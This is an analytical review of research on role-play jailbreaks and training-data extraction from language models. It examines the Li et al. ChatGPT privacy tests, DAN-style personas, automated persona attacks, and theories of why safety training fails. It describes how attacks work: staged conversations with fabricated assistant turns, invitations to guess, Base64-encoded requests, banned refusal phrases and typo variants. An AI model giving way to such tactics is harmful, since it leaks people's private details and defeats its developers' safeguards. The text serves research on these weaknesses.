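# Role-play jailbreaks and the extraction of sensitive training data from instruction-following language models

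## What does it mean to extract training data without knowing its opening words?

Training data extraction means prompting a language model and recovering training text from its output, such as a passage, a phone number or a page of a novel. This matters for privacy because developers gather training text in bulk from the web, and some of it contains names, addresses and private correspondence. It also matters for copyright because some of the text comes from books.

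The early attacks worked best for someone who already had the words that came just before the passage. With chat assistants such as ChatGPT, it seemed that attackers could also ask for the data in ordinary language, wrapping the request in a fictional scenario so that the assistant would not refuse. It is hard to establish how well this works, and the first difficulty is deciding what "memorize" and "extract" mean.

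### Why a model stores some of its training text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it estimates how likely each possible next token is. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of a whole sequence:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The program writes by picking a next token, adding it to the text and repeating. It can draw each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always take the most probable one, a method called greedy decoding.

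Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, to give a higher probability to the token that really comes next in the training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best possible solution to this task would be a model that had memorized what follows every opening in its training set. Real models come nowhere near that. But GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Carlini and colleagues studied, had abnormally low error on some individual passages, and those were the ones they could recover. Averaged over all passages, its training error was only about 10% below its error on new text, and many people took small gaps like this as evidence that large models do not memorize.

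Repetition is a large part of the explanation. GPT-2's training set included a document that listed web links, some of them many times. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times. A version with 345 million weights reproduced half of those links, and the smallest version reproduced none.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured both effects on GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training set, the Pile, is public. Each tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of test passages that a model completed word for word. They deliberately filled the test set with repeated passages, so this share is a poor guide to the Pile as a whole, where they estimate at least 1% for the 6-billion-weight model. To check whether larger models are just better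 at guessing, they gave the same passages to a GPT-2 model that was similar in size to one of the GPT-Neo models but trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them and GPT-Neo 40%. *Shared Path* (2025) reports a similar effect of size in multilingual models, although the largest model in one family was an exception.

Memorization means that the weights encode specific training text or facts. Extraction is narrower and means getting the model to output them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) estimate that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. They estimate that only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage, even when the prompt is the 50 tokens of the novel that precede the passage.

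### The verbatim-prefix attack

Suppose a training set contains this invented notice: "Choir practice moves to Thursday. If you need a lift, ring Odile Marsh on 555-0142." The text before the number is the prefix *p*, and the number is the suffix *s*. Given *p*, the model *f* produces the text *f*(*p*) by greedy decoding. The suffix *s* counts as extracted if the training data contains *p* followed directly by *s*, and *f*(*p*) = *s*.

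The GPT-Neo study uses essentially this definition. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) still divides each passage the same way, but it scores the probability of *s* given *p* instead of requiring an exact match, because a model can give a suffix a high probability and still fail to produce it in a single greedy attempt.

The suffix must be long enough that a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 25 English words. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) based this figure on news articles written after the largest public training sets were created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe. Much shorter matches are misleading. In a calibrated test by Cooper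 and colleagues, about 24% of apparent 10-token extractions were no more than the false-positive rate would produce.

Phone numbers like Odile Marsh's and email addresses are far shorter than 50 tokens, so researchers who study personal information cannot use the 50-token rule. They instead compare the output with a list of real details, which means a lucky guess can again count as extracted data.

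Models reproduce more memorized text when given longer prefixes. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the test passages from 50 tokens of preceding text and 65% from 450 tokens. An attacker therefore needs a long stretch of the original to extract some memorized text, which makes the verbatim-prefix attack a rather odd threat. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) object in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* that an attacker has no way to get the prefix if the training data is private, and can simply read the rest of the text if it is public. The method seems more useful for auditing a model than for stealing data from it.

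Extraction does not always need the opening words, and the original attack on GPT-2 did not use them. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples, some from an empty prompt and some from snippets of 5 to 10 tokens taken from unrelated web pages. They ranked the samples by whether GPT-2 assigned them unusually high probability, for instance by comparison with a smaller model or an ordinary file-compression program, and inspected 1,800. Of these, 604 contained memorized text, including 32 with contact details, half of which belonged to private individuals. When they later tried to reproduce the 273 passages found with web snippets, none reliably reappeared from the same snippet, but nearly all did when the prompt contained everything that preceded them in the source.

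Nasr and colleagues repeated this kind of attack on a much larger scale, using random five-token prompts from Wikipedia. They compared the results with a set of passages that earlier researchers had tested with true prefixes on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. The model reproduced about 5,000 of those passages when given the true prefix. Random prompting recovered just over a third of these, along with 618 passages that the true prefix had missed.

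Random prompting can leak real training data, but it is of little use to someone who wants the address of one particular person. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), 5,000 runs of the same 6-billion-weight model (GPT-J) from an empty email header produced an average of 374 distinct addresses, all of them present in its training data.

### Recalling a passage and associating a detail

An attacker who wants a particular person's details but lacks the original text has to start from something else, most obviously the person's name. Huang and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to separate memorization from association. In their terms, a model has memorized a detail if some sequence from the training data prompts the model to produce it. It can associate the detail with its owner if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt, usually containing the owner's name,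 that makes the model produce it. For the invented notice, a test of memorization would supply the sentence about choir practice and the lift, while a test of association would only ask for Odile Marsh's number.

They ran both tests on GPT-Neo with 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt company's email that is part of the Pile. They left out Enron's own addresses, which follow such a regular pattern that a correct answer would not be evidence of memorization. The largest model they tested, with 2.7 billion weights, had the following results.

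| What the prompt contained | Correct addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address | 285 | 8.80% |
| The 100 tokens before it | 246 | 7.60% |
| The 50 tokens before it | 177 | 5.47% |
| The name, inside a copied email-header format | 40 | 1.24% |
| The name, in a plain sentence | 1 | 0.03% |

The main result, seen in the gap between the first and last rows, is that these models recalled passages but were very poor at association. The fourth row is a hybrid. Huang and colleagues designed that prompt after noticing how addresses tend to appear in the corpus, and they admit that this breaks their definition of association.

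They also gave the model the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. Accuracy rose to about 12% with no solved examples and 37% with five. A simple rule that builds addresses from names scored higher under the same conditions, at 16% and 47%, so the model was probably doing much the same as the rule.

Larger models are better, up to a point, at associating names with personal details. In *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023) extended the test to a model with 20 billion weights and recovered 3.31% of email addresses with the header-style prompt, and about 1% of phone numbers. Accuracy was higher when a name and a detail appeared together more often or closer to each other in the training text. The plain-sentence prompt still produced only one correct address out of 3,294.

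The models may have memorized even less than these small numbers suggest. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested name-based prompts in 32 languages on the mGPT family. Roughly 80% of the email addresses recovered were at common public domains such as Gmail, with the owner's name making up most of the part before the @ sign. When they excluded cases where the prompt gave away much of the answer, recovery fell to almost nothing. The models are fairly small and none was trained to follow instructions, so the result does not establish what a modern assistant can do. It does show that a correct address is weak evidence of memorization when the name alone would suggest it.

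### From text completion to chat

Nearly all the models discussed so far are base models, which are trained only to predict the next token. Few people use base models directly. Developers usually add instruction tuning, which teaches a model to carry out requests, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. They also train the model to decline certain requests, often using human ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A model with this extra training is called an aligned model.

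A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an aligned model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) write in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* that such prompts may elicit private information as well as harmful or toxic content. In role-play, one common form of jailbreak, the attacker surrounds the actual request with a persona, a scenario and rules for answering.

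A few-shot prompt contains solved examples, such as the five name-and-address pairs in Huang and colleagues' test, while a zero-shot prompt contains none. In work on extraction, it is useful to require also that a zero-shot prompt share no text with the passage sought. Huang and colleagues call their header-style prompt zero-shot, but it does not meet this stricter definition.

Someone trying to extract training data from an aligned chat model faces three obstacles, and Nasr and colleagues describe the first two from their work on ChatGPT. One is the chat format. A base model continues whatever text it gets, but chat software wraps the user's words in a dialogue template and adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model always begins a new reply. Someone who types in the choir notice up to the word "on" will probably get a question about choir practice instead of the rest of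 the notice.

This obstacle belongs to the interface more than to the weights. With open models, researchers can skip the chat format and measure the probability of the suffix directly. Satvaty and colleagues did so on three instruction-tuned models and found text that remained extractable from its prefix, even with another document placed in front. The longer the prefix, the less the added document mattered. (They added retrieved documents, not chat templates, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

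The second obstacle is that the model may evade the request. Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue a passage about the BBC that they later showed it had memorized, and it replied that the information was incomplete. They then tried their random-snippet method, asking the model to repeat each snippet and continue it. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, 0.02% were part of a 50-token run that also appeared in the team's nine-terabyte collection of web text. For a presumably comparable OpenAI model without the chat training, the figure was at least 0.85%. Memorized text was still in ChatGPT's weights despite its alignment training. The same team found another kind of prompt that pushed ChatGPT out of its chat style, and they used it to extract more than 10,000 memorized passages for about $200.

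The third obstacle is that the attacker must identify the data without quoting it. In the classic attack, the prefix both selects the passage and starts the model reciting it. Without a prefix, the attacker has to use something else, such as a person's name, a book's title or a description of a document, and the model has to connect that to the text. Base models did badly at this kind of association. Quoting more of the target does not help either, because the model's output is then no longer good evidence of memorization. When Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned model to repeat passages back, it repeated passages that were not in its training data as reliably as passages that were.

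Role-play bears most directly on refusal. It is much less obvious why a persona would help a model find the right passage.

### The claim

*Privacy in Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of privacy attacks and defences, presents role-play as a full solution to the problem of extracting training data without knowing its opening words. It divides extraction into two kinds. The first, verbatim prefix extraction, includes the original attack on GPT-2 and its successors. (The survey describes GPT-2 as completing text when given verbatim prefixes about personal information, which fits the later studies better than the original attack.) The second, jailbreaking, exploits a model's ability to follow instructions and understand context, and recovers sensitive training data "even without knowing the verbatim prefixes". The survey's example is a role-play prompt that tells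 the model it may do anything. It reports that such prompts have extracted sensitive information "even in zero-shot settings".

This is the claim to test, and the survey offers little support for it. Li and colleagues cite two works for the zero-shot part: *Jailbreaker* by Deng and colleagues, and an earlier paper by Li and other co-authors that tested ChatGPT. Most of the other studies under the same heading are about getting models to answer harmful requests, which a model can do without reproducing any of its training data.

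The claim holds as worded only if an aligned model gives real training data to someone who has none of the surrounding text, and does so because of the role-play. A phone number obtained through role-play would not support the claim if the model also gives that number in reply to a plain question, or if the number is a plausible invention.

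## What did the first role-play tests on ChatGPT recover?

The zero-shot extraction claim in the survey by Li and colleagues rests mainly on an experiment from spring 2023. In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked the chatbot for the contact details of several hundred real people, first directly and then through role-play.

ChatGPT was a harder target than the base models of earlier studies because it could refuse requests and outsiders could not inspect its weights or training data. Italy had banned the service over privacy concerns. Li and colleagues mention that they got some personal information out of earlier versions just by asking, but the March 2023 version usually refused.

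### How the test worked

Most of the names came from the Enron emails. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released several hundred thousand of them during its investigation of the company, and *The Secret Sharer* (2018) notes that some contain social security and credit card numbers. Li and colleagues could not check whether ChatGPT had been trained on the emails, but thought it likely because several popular websites host copies.

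The researchers took 100 frequent addresses at Enron's own domain from the emails, then dropped 12 organizational ones that they judged invalid. They also took 100 infrequent addresses at other domains and 300 phone numbers. They added the work email addresses and phone numbers of 50 computer science professors, which were on university web pages.

The test was zero-shot in the strict sense, and Li and colleagues modelled it on the association test by Huang and colleagues.

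They put the question in three ways:

- **Direct question.** They simply asked for the person's address or number.
- **Role-play.** They first sent a prompt from Reddit that gives the model a persona free of its usual rules. They waited for the reply and then asked the question.
- **Staged conversation.** They wrote the start of the conversation themselves, including the assistant's side of it. ChatGPT received a history in which it seemed to have accepted the persona already. The question followed, with an invitation to guess if the model did not know the answer or had ethical objections to giving it.

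The staged conversation is the "multi-step" attack of the title. Li and colleagues devised it because ChatGPT still sometimes refused under role-play alone.

A script took the first email address in a reply as ChatGPT's answer and compared it with the real one. Because ChatGPT's answer can vary between attempts, Li and colleagues also collected five replies per person and recorded whether any of them was right. For the staged conversation, they tried choosing among the five by showing ChatGPT the candidates as a multiple-choice question and by majority voting, which takes the most frequent address.

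### More answers, and some correct ones

The percentages in this table are shares of everyone in the group, including people for whom ChatGPT offered no address.

| How they asked | Frequent Enron addresses (88) | Infrequent addresses (100) | Professors' addresses (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0 offered, 0 right (0%) | 1 offered, 0 right (0%) | 1 offered, 0 right (0%) |
| Role-play | 46 offered, 26 right (29.55%) | 50 offered, 0 right (0%) | 10 offered, 2 right (4%) |
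| Staged conversation | 85 offered, 37 right (42.04%) | 97 offered, 0 right (0%) | 48 offered, 2 right (4%) |
| Staged, with multiple choice | 83 offered, 51 right (57.95%) | 98 offered, 0 right (0%) | 44 offered, 2 right (4%) |
| Staged, with majority voting | 83 offered, 52 right (59.09%) | 98 offered, 0 right (0%) | 44 offered, 2 right (4%) |

In the first column, role-play appears highly successful. Li and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had memorized some personal information, and that its safety training could prevent extraction through direct questions but not through the staged conversation.

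The zero for direct questions is slightly misleading, though. When Li and colleagues collected five replies to the direct question for each of the 88 Enron employees, at least one reply contained the right address for 7 employees. ChatGPT did not refuse every time, so an attacker who kept asking could have got a few of these addresses without role-play. By the same measure, role-play recovered the addresses of 54 employees, and the staged conversation recovered 70.

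The staged conversation made ChatGPT answer more often, as one would expect from an invitation to guess, but there is no sign that it made the answers more accurate. Compared with role-play alone, it produced 39 more Enron addresses but only 11 more correct ones, and the share of offered addresses that were correct fell from 57% to 44%. For the professors, it produced 38 more addresses but no more correct ones.

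Majority voting did improve the results. Li and colleagues read this as further evidence of memorization, but voting alone cannot show that, because it only selects the model's most probable answer, which can be a good guess as easily as a memorized one.

### The correct addresses were easy to guess

The results differed most between the two Enron groups. With the staged conversation, ChatGPT offered addresses for 97 of the 100 people in the infrequent group, and all 97 were wrong. Collecting five replies per person still produced no correct address. The number of addresses offered means little by itself because, as *On the Privacy of LLMs* points out, a model asked to continue a sentence about sending an email almost always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists.

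Repetition in the training data could explain the contrast, but so could the format of the addresses. All the frequent addresses are at Enron, and all the infrequent ones are elsewhere. Enron built most of its staff addresses from the employee's first name, a dot and the last name. Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that ChatGPT may have used this pattern to construct the right answers. If the invented Odile Marsh had worked at Enron, anyone who knew the pattern could have worked out her address without having seen it.

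Huang and colleagues had excluded Enron's own addresses for this reason, and Shao and colleagues did the same. ChatGPT therefore did well only on the kind of address that the earlier studies had rejected as a test. The infrequent group is the one comparable with theirs, and it gives no indication that ChatGPT was better at association than a small base model. (Nor does it show that ChatGPT was worse. The best name-based prompt in Huang and colleagues' study recovered 1.24% of addresses, which would be about one success in a sample of 100.)

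The wording of the question may have made guessing easier still. In the paper's main text, the question contains only the person's name, but the template in the appendix also has a slot for a domain and an instruction to draw on knowledge of that domain. If Li and colleagues put Enron in the slot, ChatGPT had the second half of the address from the prompt and could guess the first half from the pattern. This would also explain why most of the domains in ChatGPT's answers were correct, which Li and colleagues mention in support of memorization.

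ChatGPT had probably trained on the Enron emails, and it may well have memorized some of the 88 addresses rather than guessing them all. We can't determine how many from this experiment because it has no matched comparison, such as a list of invented employees. The difference hardly matters to someone who receives spam at a guessed address, but it does matter for the survey's claim, which is about recovering training data.

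### Phone numbers and professors

Phone numbers can't be guessed from a name, so they are a better test of memorization. ChatGPT got none of the 300 Enron numbers or 50 university numbers completely right.

Li and colleagues also found some partial matches of at least six digits. All the phone numbers were in the ten-digit US format, and the matching digits were usually the area code and the three digits after it. People in the same office often share those six digits, so a partial match may only reflect where the person worked.

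ChatGPT gave phone numbers less often than email addresses, and Li and colleagues suggest that it may treat phone numbers as more sensitive. Refusals could explain some of the failures, but not the wrong numbers that ChatGPT gave. Luo and colleagues got similar results with base models that had not been trained to refuse. Their name-based prompts recovered very few phone numbers, and in every successful case the digits also appeared in the owner's email address.

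The professors are probably the most realistic targets in the study, and ChatGPT gave addresses for them less often. Role-play alone produced addresses for only 10 of the 50. Two were correct, and the more elaborate methods did not improve on that. With five replies per person, no method found more than seven correct addresses. Many universities build addresses from names, so some of the correct ones may be guesses. Li and colleagues suspect that well-known people are at greater risk, which is plausible, but two correct addresses are too few to show it.

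Li and colleagues also tested three open chat models with about 7 billion weights each: Vicuna, Llama 2 Chat and Guanaco. Direct questions produced no correct details from any of them. The staged conversation produced 8 correct Enron addresses from Llama 2 Chat, 3 from Vicuna and none from Guanaco, and each model also gave one professor's address correctly. None of the models gave a correct phone number for any of 30 professors. Vicuna offered no Enron addresses when asked directly and 59 in the staged conversation, but 56 of those were wrong.

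### One email recovered in full

The best evidence of extraction is in an appendix, where Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the full text of 50 emails from a single sender. Each prompt named the Enron dataset and gave the email's sender, receiver, date, subject line and message ID, a code unique to each email, but none of the body.

On average, ChatGPT reproduced little of the real emails. Its versions contained about 12% of their words, whether it was asked directly (11.60%) or through the staged conversation (12.35%). Any two office emails share some words, so much of this overlap is probably coincidence. A stricter measure, which takes account of matching runs of up to four words, came to 0.00% for both the direct question and role-play, and 0.14% for the staged conversation. Li and colleagues also scored how many names and contact details ChatGPT recovered. The direct question scored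 highest, but only because ChatGPT repeated the email addresses that were in the prompt.

In one case, however, the staged conversation produced a verbatim email of about 140 words, far beyond the usual 50-token minimum. Nobody could guess such a text from a date and a subject line, and the prompt contained none of it, so ChatGPT must have memorized the email. Li and colleagues argue that extracting text this way is a more realistic threat than the verbatim-prefix attack.

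ChatGPT reproduced two shorter emails almost completely, but it added a time of day to one and left out the sentence that gave a colleague's phone number from the other. Successes like these must have been very rare, since the average was 0.14%.

Li and colleagues then varied the identifiers in the prompt. The date and subject line together recovered 13.34% of the words, slightly more than the full set of identifiers, while the message ID seemed to help little. The differences are small, but they are relevant to identifying a passage without quoting it, because even a unique label can fail as a cue if the model has not learned to connect it with the text.

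This email supports the survey's claim much better than the addresses do. Direct questions scored 0.00%, which suggests that they recovered nothing comparable, so the role-play may have mattered. But the email is about where to hold company meetings and comes from a famous public archive, so it is weak evidence for a general claim about sensitive training data.

### New Bing needed no jailbreak

Li and colleagues asked New Bing, which combined a ChatGPT-type model with Microsoft's search engine, similar questions. New Bing usually answered direct questions, so they did not use role-play. The table compares its results with the best results any method got from ChatGPT with one final answer per person.

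| Detail requested | ChatGPT, best method | New Bing, direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Professors' email addresses | 2 of 50 (4%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Professors' phone numbers | 0 of 50 (0%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Frequent Enron addresses | 52 of 88 (59%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Infrequent Enron-archive addresses | 0 of 100 (0%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Li and colleagues suspect that the search engine accounts for most of this. New Bing pointed to much the same websites as ordinary Bing, and it could find a professor's home page and copy the email address. One professor had written "[at]" instead of @ to prevent automated collection, but New Bing converted the address to the normal form when asked. It did worse on the Enron archive, where most names and addresses are in stored files that are harder to reach through a search.

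An attacker could get email addresses from New Bing without supplying a name. Li and colleagues gave it only a domain and asked for examples of people with their addresses. It got 14 of 21 right for universities, 21 of 21 for Enron and 3 of 10 for other domains in the Enron archive. A model that relies on memorized training data does far worse at this. When Luo and colleagues asked the largest mGPT model for lists of email addresses, only about 0.3% of the results were real, and the output often included generic addresses, such as those for an information desk.

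New Bing's answers came mostly from live web pages rather than the model's weights, so they are not training data extraction. They were still the greater privacy risk for the professors, because an attacker could ask the search assistant a plain question instead of trying to extract the information from ChatGPT's memory. Anyone who repeats the role-play test on an assistant with web access has to rule out search before counting a correct phone number as memorized.

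### The survey's other citation

The remaining paper is *Jailbreaker*. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) present the same research under its later title, *MasterKey*, which the survey lists as a separate entry. They tested jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, using questions in four categories that all the providers prohibited, including violations of rights and privacy.

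With 85 existing jailbreak prompts, many of which use role-play, the privacy questions succeeded in 24.88% of attempts on GPT-3.5, 9.71% on GPT-4, and less than 1% on Bard and Bing Chat. Deng and colleagues then trained a model to write new jailbreak prompts, which raised the success rate on privacy questions to 49.45% for GPT-3.5, 18.26% for GPT-4, 16.60% for Bard, and 18.40% for Bing Chat.

In this study, an attempt succeeds if the chatbot tries to answer a prohibited question, so these figures are not rates of data leakage. Deng and colleagues state that they did not check whether the answers were accurate. An invented home address would count as much as a real one. They also did not compare the answers with training data, so their results are evidence about refusal but not about memorization.

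Bing almost never answered Deng and colleagues' privacy questions when given existing jailbreak prompts, but it readily answered Li and colleagues' plain requests for email addresses. Microsoft's safeguards probably did not classify looking up a professor's published address as a violation. A success rate for "privacy" questions depends heavily on what information they request.

The survey's zero-shot claim therefore depends on Li and colleagues' experiment alone.

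## Why do models trained to refuse give way to role-play?

In Li and colleagues' test, ChatGPT offered email addresses far more often under role-play than when asked directly. The persona gave it no information about the people, so it must have made the model less likely to refuse. Researchers attribute this mainly to conflicts and gaps in a model's training, or to the helpful assistant being just one of many characters the model can play. Neither explanation covers whether the model's answers are correct.

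### Conflicts and gaps in training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways in which safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by breaking an instruction or producing very improbable text.

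Suppose someone asks for the phone number of Odile Marsh, the invented choir member. If the question is direct, there is little to weigh against a refusal. Now suppose the prompt first assigns the model a character, with harmless-looking rules about how that character begins each reply. Instruction tuning favours following the rules. What happens next depends on prediction, because the model writes its reply from left to right:

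P(reply) = P(opening) × P(rest | opening)

In ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows a cheerful, cooperative opening, so once the model has produced such an opening, it is more likely to answer than to refuse. In their staged conversation, Li and colleagues wrote the model's acceptance of the persona themselves, so the model did not have to produce it.

The other failure is mismatched generalization. A model learns from a wide variety of text in its initial training, but its safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples. The model can therefore understand requests in forms that its safety training never covered. A model trained to refuse plain questions about private phone numbers might still answer the same questions when they are asked in an unusual format or in the middle of a long fictional scenario.

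Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on 32 harmful requests, which they took or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. To test the role of competing objectives, they changed one detail of a prompt at a time. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests when they required it to begin with a cooperative phrase, but with 6% when they required it to begin with "Hello!". It complied with 25% when they banned the usual phrases of a refusal, and with none when they reversed those rules. The specific instructions matter, although the differences amount to only five and eight requests out of 32.

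To test mismatched generalization, they wrote the requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and asked for encoded replies. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests, because it had learned to read Base64 but not to refuse requests written in it. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand them.

Role-play could exploit either failure. Wei and colleagues classify the best-known persona prompt as a case of competing objectives, because it combines detailed instructions about a character with a required opening for the reply. But an elaborate persona may also be unlike anything in the safety training. A weakness of the theory is that almost any successful jailbreak can easily be assigned to one of the two categories afterwards.

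Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two failures a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports some support for mismatched generalization, because attacks that a model resisted separately could succeed in combination. However, combining attacks might also worsen the conflict between objectives, so this result does not distinguish the two explanations very well.

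### The assistant as one character among many

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by placing a description of a helpful assistant and a sample of its dialogue before the conversation. The model then continues the text as such an assistant plausibly would. The user's messages become part of the same text and, as they accumulate, can extend or overwrite the original description. The model may then continue as a different character, drawing on the novels, screenplays and interviews in its training data.

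On this account, the model does not settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object does not actually select one. If the player regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. In the same way, a conversation leaves many characters possible and gradually narrows the range. In a simplified form:

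P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(character | conversation) × P(reply | conversation, character)

The sum runs over all the characters the model might play. *R²A* (2026) gives a more general version of this equation and notes that the model need not have separate parts for selecting a character and acting it out. Suppose, for illustration, that the usual assistant gives out a phone number 1% of the time and an indiscreet receptionist does so 80% of the time. A prompt that makes the two characters equally likely would raise the overall rate from 1% to about 40%, though the phone numbers given out would not necessarily be correct.

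Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and said it was unclear how well their account applies after further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah updated it in 2026 with the Persona Selection Model. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes it, a model first learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Under this model, a jailbreak persona has to displace a character that the developer has deliberately strengthened, rather than one that rests only on a few lines of description.

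Unlike Wei and colleagues' theory, the character account predicts that the choice of persona matters even if the rules for answering stay the same, and that a conversation can change the character without any instruction to play a role.

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, tested something close to the second prediction. They gave eight models a personality through the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation). They then tried to reverse it using only user messages, and measured the change with personality questionnaires. An explicit role-play prompt had no effect on GPT-4o on one questionnaire, but produced 92% of the maximum possible change on DeepSeek-V3. The researchers' own method, which just inserted questions with answers typical of the opposite personality, produced 90% on GPT-4o.

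This fits the character account, but the inserted material looked much like the test that followed, so GPT-4o may partly have been continuing a pattern of answers. However, Sandhan and colleagues also found changes in simulated tutoring, mental health and customer support. They measured only personality and did not test willingness to answer prohibited questions.

If refusal belongs to a character, strengthening the character should also protect against unfamiliar attacks. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao et al., 2026) trained models on the answers that a conscientious fictional person would give to questions about personality and values, plus a small number of refusals. Compared with standard refusal training, this generally gave better protection against unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, and the models rejected fewer harmless questions. The gains were more consistent for base models than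 for instruction-tuned models. The new training data also covered more varied situations, which should help if the real problem is mismatched generalization.

The character account does not explain every jailbreak. Encoding a request in Base64, for example, involves no character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also distinguishes prompts that change the assistant's personality from those that request harmful material for a history project or a work of fiction. For persona prompts, measurements inside models seem to fit the account. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model moving away from its default assistant character during a jailbreak.

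### From "Do Anything Now" to automated personas

Role-play jailbreaks began as a hobby among Reddit and Discord users, who shared prompts soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The most famous persona was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a version of ChatGPT supposedly free of OpenAI's rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found the first prompt of this family in a Reddit post from 8 January 2023. They collected 15,140 prompts from the following year or so, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks resembled ordinary prompts for games and stories, which also ask ChatGPT to play a character, so a developer can't block role-play without losing a popular use of the product.

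Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families, many of which use personas or fictional worlds, and tried them on six models. They used 390 questions in 13 prohibited categories, including privacy. They counted a reply as a success if another model judged that it answered the question.

| Model | Plain question | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
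| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 13.3% | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22.0% | 58.5% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 | 26.0% | 57.2% | 98.7% |
| Vicuna | 30.0% | 55.9% | 96.7% |
| ChatGLM | 60.0% | 56.7% | 96.0% |
| Dolly | 83.3% | 82.5% | 90.7% |

On average, the jailbreak prompts increased answers only from the four models that usually refused. ChatGLM and Dolly already answered most of the questions, and the average prompt made them slightly less likely to answer. This is consistent with the prompts removing refusals and doing little else.

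The privacy figures are weak evidence about extraction. Shen and colleagues' example for the category is a question about how to collect personal information unlawfully, which a model can answer with general advice, without revealing anything about a real person.

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested four popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi et al., 2023) then automated the writing of personas. For each of 43 prohibited topics, GPT-4 invented characters willing to help with it, such as a propagandist when the topic was disinformation, and wrote prompts to introduce them. The process took minutes and cost less than $3 per topic.

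| Model | Role-play method | Plain request | With role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Best shared prompt, Wei and colleagues | 3% | 97% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Best shared prompt, Wei and colleagues | 3% | 75% |
| Claude v1.3 (April 2023) | The same prompt, Wei and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Automated personas, Shah and colleagues | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 (2023) | Automated personas, Shah and colleagues | 1.40% | 61.03% |
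| Vicuna-33B (2023) | Automated personas, Shah and colleagues | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The two sets of results are not directly comparable because Wei and colleagues report results for the best of several prompts, while Shah and colleagues average over all the personas they generated. Shah and colleagues' figures are also probably too low, because their automatic judge missed about a third of the harmful replies.

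### Has the effect shrunk?

Developers have made the jailbreak prompts they know about less effective. When Shen and colleagues repeated their test on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of the major prompts across all categories had fallen from 68.5% to 10.3%. The success rate of plain questions had hardly changed, at about 41%, so OpenAI had apparently blocked the prompts without making the model more cautious about the questions. Small changes to the wording undid some of this. Adding typos to 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

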